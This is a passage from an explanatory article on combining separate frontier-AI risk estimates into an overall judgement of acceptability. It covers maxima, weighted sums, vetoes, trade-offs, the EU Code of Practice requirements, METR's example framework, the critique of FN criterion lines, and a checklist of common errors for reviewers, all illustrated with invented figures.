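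With only three pathways, using the highest value in place of the sum does little harm, but with several hundred scenarios the sum could be more than a hundred times the highest value. To guard against this, the workbook also prints a matrix that counts the scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood, but a busy reader may look only at the headline figure. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that a single figure for a whole system loses critical information.

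**Weighted sums** give some risks more influence than others. Ziosi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Schmitz and colleagues for this approach, which lets the assessor raise the weights of the hazards that matter most in a particular context. Weighting makes sense if society cares more about some harms than others, for example because they are irreversible. But counting loss of control twice in the invented example gives 0.00496, which is no longer a number of events, so it can't be compared with a limit of 0.003 events a year.

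Weighted sums of ratings are worse. If each step on a scale stands for ten times as much risk, a model rated 5 on one pathway and 1 on the other two carries about 33 times as much risk as a model rated 3 on all three. With equal weights, however, the first model scores 7 and the second scores 9.

**A veto** means that one unacceptable risk makes the whole system unacceptable. Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether to apply one. A veto prevents anyone from excusing a serious biological danger by pointing to excellent cyber defences. But if it were the only test, the invented example would pass, because every pathway is below 0.003. A veto also gives a great deal of power to the team with the most cautious estimates.

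**Trade-offs**, by contrast, allow a reduction in one risk to offset an increase in another. Established risk management has a version of this called "globally at least equivalent". For example, the AI agent from the first section watches for customers who want help with pathogens, but it needs broad access to the developer's systems. Suppose it halves the frequency of biological misuse at every number of deaths and raises the frequency of loss of control by a tenth.

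| Invented F(N), events per year | Before | With the agent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| N = 1,000 | 0.00396 | 0.00308 | −22% |
| N = 100,000 | 0.00097 | 0.00079 | −19% |
| N = 10 million | 0.00021 | 0.000225 | +7% |

Someone who checked only the first two rows would approve the agent, but it makes the largest disasters more frequent. The total at N = 1,000 is also still above 0.003. A trade-off rule compares the new risk with the old one, so a change can pass if it slightly reduces a total that remains unacceptable. The rule also treats the two estimates as equally reliable, even though the reduction may be based on tests and the increase on a guess.

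### What the EU Code asks for

Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's Code of Practice requires signatories to describe in advance how they will decide whether each systemic risk "and the overall systemic risk" are acceptable, and to justify why their criteria ensure that the risks are acceptable. Under Measure 4.2, they may develop, release or use a model only if its risks pass, so one unacceptable risk rules out a model even if the overall risk is acceptable. The EU's AI Act has similar wording for a different class of products, high-risk AI systems, whose providers must judge both the remaining risk from each hazard and the overall remaining risk to be acceptable.

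The Code gives no method for combining the separate risks into an overall one. Signatories have to define tiers for each of the main risks based on what the model can do, and these tiers give no quantities to add up. The Code does require estimates of probability and severity, but signatories can express them in words such as "moderate". The overall risk includes the three pathways here, harmful manipulation and any other systemic risk the signatory identifies. It is assessed for one model, so it covers less than society's total.

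The criteria must include a safety margin for things like later improvements in the model, tests that miss some of its abilities, and safeguards that people get around. The total must still be checked even if each risk has its own margin. If each pathway in the invented example were capped at 0.002, a third below the limit, all three would still pass even though their sum exceeds the limit.

METR, which tests AI models and advises on safety policy, wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) for an imaginary developer. The framework notes that the Code requires developers to define a process for judging overall risk beforehand but does not prescribe a particular one. The August version offered three possible approaches. One was a limit on a single outcome, a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Another was a list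 of severe outcomes to avoid, taken from Wisakanto and colleagues. The November version keeps only the third, a suggestion from the US standards agency NIST to multiply impact by likelihood. This gives the size of one risk, so the developer would still have to decide how to combine several.

The imaginary developer promises to stop if either an individual risk or the overall risk is unacceptable. It lists the evidence it will consider, including test results, risk models and incident data, and has internal and external teams review the proposed decision. An outsider couldn't repeat the judgement or tell which change in the evidence would have reversed it, though the process may well produce sensible decisions. METR doesn't present the draft as its own recommendation, and says it doesn't believe the draft reduces risks to acceptable levels.

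Real frameworks seem to have the same gap. In their 2026 review, Ziosi and colleagues call overall risk acceptance "underdeveloped" for frontier AI. Developers' frameworks often omit the method for combining risks or leave it implicit, and many also leave out the safety margin. Some developers, such as Meta, use capability thresholds to stop a release, while others, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, use them to trigger stronger safeguards. The review covers developers in general, so it can't show how well the Code's signatories comply with Measure 4.1, but it gives little reason to expect that they have solved the problem.

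Ziosi and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to AI itself. Citing Schmitz and colleagues, they say that one model has many uses, that some of its risks are much easier to quantify than others, and that few researchers have examined whether the usual aggregation methods apply to AI. Economic losses, deaths, damage to public trust and violations of rights may also seem impossible to compare. This is a strong objection to a single score for all risks, but a weaker one to adding the three pathways here, whose severities are all measured in deaths. A signatory could at least publish that total at several values of N, set a limit for it, and judge manipulation and other risks separately.

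### The case against criterion lines

Some specialists reject criterion lines altogether. Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argue that the lines are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. An invented case shows how, applying the earlier line with a slope of 1, which allows 3/N events a year, to three industrial plants.

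| Invented plant | Accidents per year | Average deaths per year | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 that kill 1,000 | 4 | Fails at N = 1,000 |
| B | 0.27 that kill 10, 0.027 that kill 100 and 0.003 that kill 1,000 | 8.4 | Passes |
| C | 0.4 that kill 10 | 4 | Fails at N = 10 |

Plant A fails because it exceeds the frequency limit at one level of severity. Plant B passes because its frequency is exactly at the limit at every level, even though it kills more than twice as many people on average as plant A.

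The inconsistency appears when the regulator is unsure which type of plant it is assessing. Suppose a new plant is equally likely to be like A or like C. Its expected frequency is 0.002 a year at N = 1,000 and 0.202 at N = 10. Both are below the line, so the plant passes. But the regulator would reject it after learning that it was like either A or C.

Evans and Verlander propose minimising expected disutility instead, which means choosing the option with the lowest average harm. If harm is the number of deaths, plant A, plant C and the uncertain plant all score 4, so the contradiction disappears. A regulator who thinks one accident with 1,000 deaths is worse than 100 accidents with 10 deaths each can give large accidents extra weight.

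For AI, this remedy puts most of the weight on the least certain part of the curve. The average in the invented example already depends heavily on the death toll assumed for the top band, and giving large events extra weight would increase that dependence. Minimising harm also ranks the available options without showing whether even the best one is acceptable, which is the question under Measure 4.1.

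A reasonable compromise is to compare safeguards by average harm, and to judge whether the total risk is acceptable by limiting its frequency at several death tolls, with some tolerance for curves that only just cross the limit. The objection doesn't weaken the case for adding the pathways together, because average harm is also a sum over all of them.

### A checklist for reviewers

A reviewer who receives a finished profile can look for the signs below and ask the question beside each one.

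| Error | Sign | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed scope | One curve covers a single model and another covers society | Whose AI, and which year, does each curve cover? |
| Mixed events | One team counts attempts and another counts campaigns | What would each team count as one event? |
| Mixed units | Cyberattacks that hurt nobody appear as deaths | How many of these deaths are really financial losses? |
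| Mixed baselines | Only some teams have subtracted the risk without AI | What would each frequency be if AI didn't exist? |
| Double counting | Two lists include an attack or pandemic caused by an AI system | Which scenarios fit two pathways, and where does each one count? |
| Missing scenarios | No list includes attacks without a human attacker | Which team covers each combination of cause and means? |
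| Adding deaths instead of frequencies | The total's death tolls are sums of the teams' death tolls | Did the analyst add the curves at the same N? |
| Adding medians | The experts gave "best guesses" | Are these means or medians? |
| Common causes left out | Every estimate assumes that nobody has stolen a model's weights | Does the average include the bad years? |
| Escalation left out | The biosecurity team assumes that hospitals and power grids keep working | Could one disaster make another deadlier? |
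| Attackers who can't switch | A new safeguard lowers one row and changes no other | What would the blocked attackers do next? |
| Errors treated as independent | The total has a narrow range, but every team used the same experts or tests | Which uncertain inputs do the pathways share? |
| Uneven caution | One team chose high values to be safe | Is each figure a best estimate or a cautious one? |
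| A tail that depends on one guess | One row supplies nearly all of the total at the highest N | How far would that estimate have to move to change the conclusion? |
| Unlabelled shares | Someone calls a pathway "most of the risk" | Most of the events or most of the deaths, and at what N? |
| Limits only on the parts | Every pathway passes, and there is no total | Does the sum pass the same limit? |
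| A limit used more than once | Each developer compares itself with society's whole limit | Do all the shares add up to the limit or less? |
| The worst rating used as a total | The overall rating equals the highest single rating | How many other scenarios come close to it? |
| A limit at one point | The comparison covers only one number of deaths | Does the total still pass further along the curve? |
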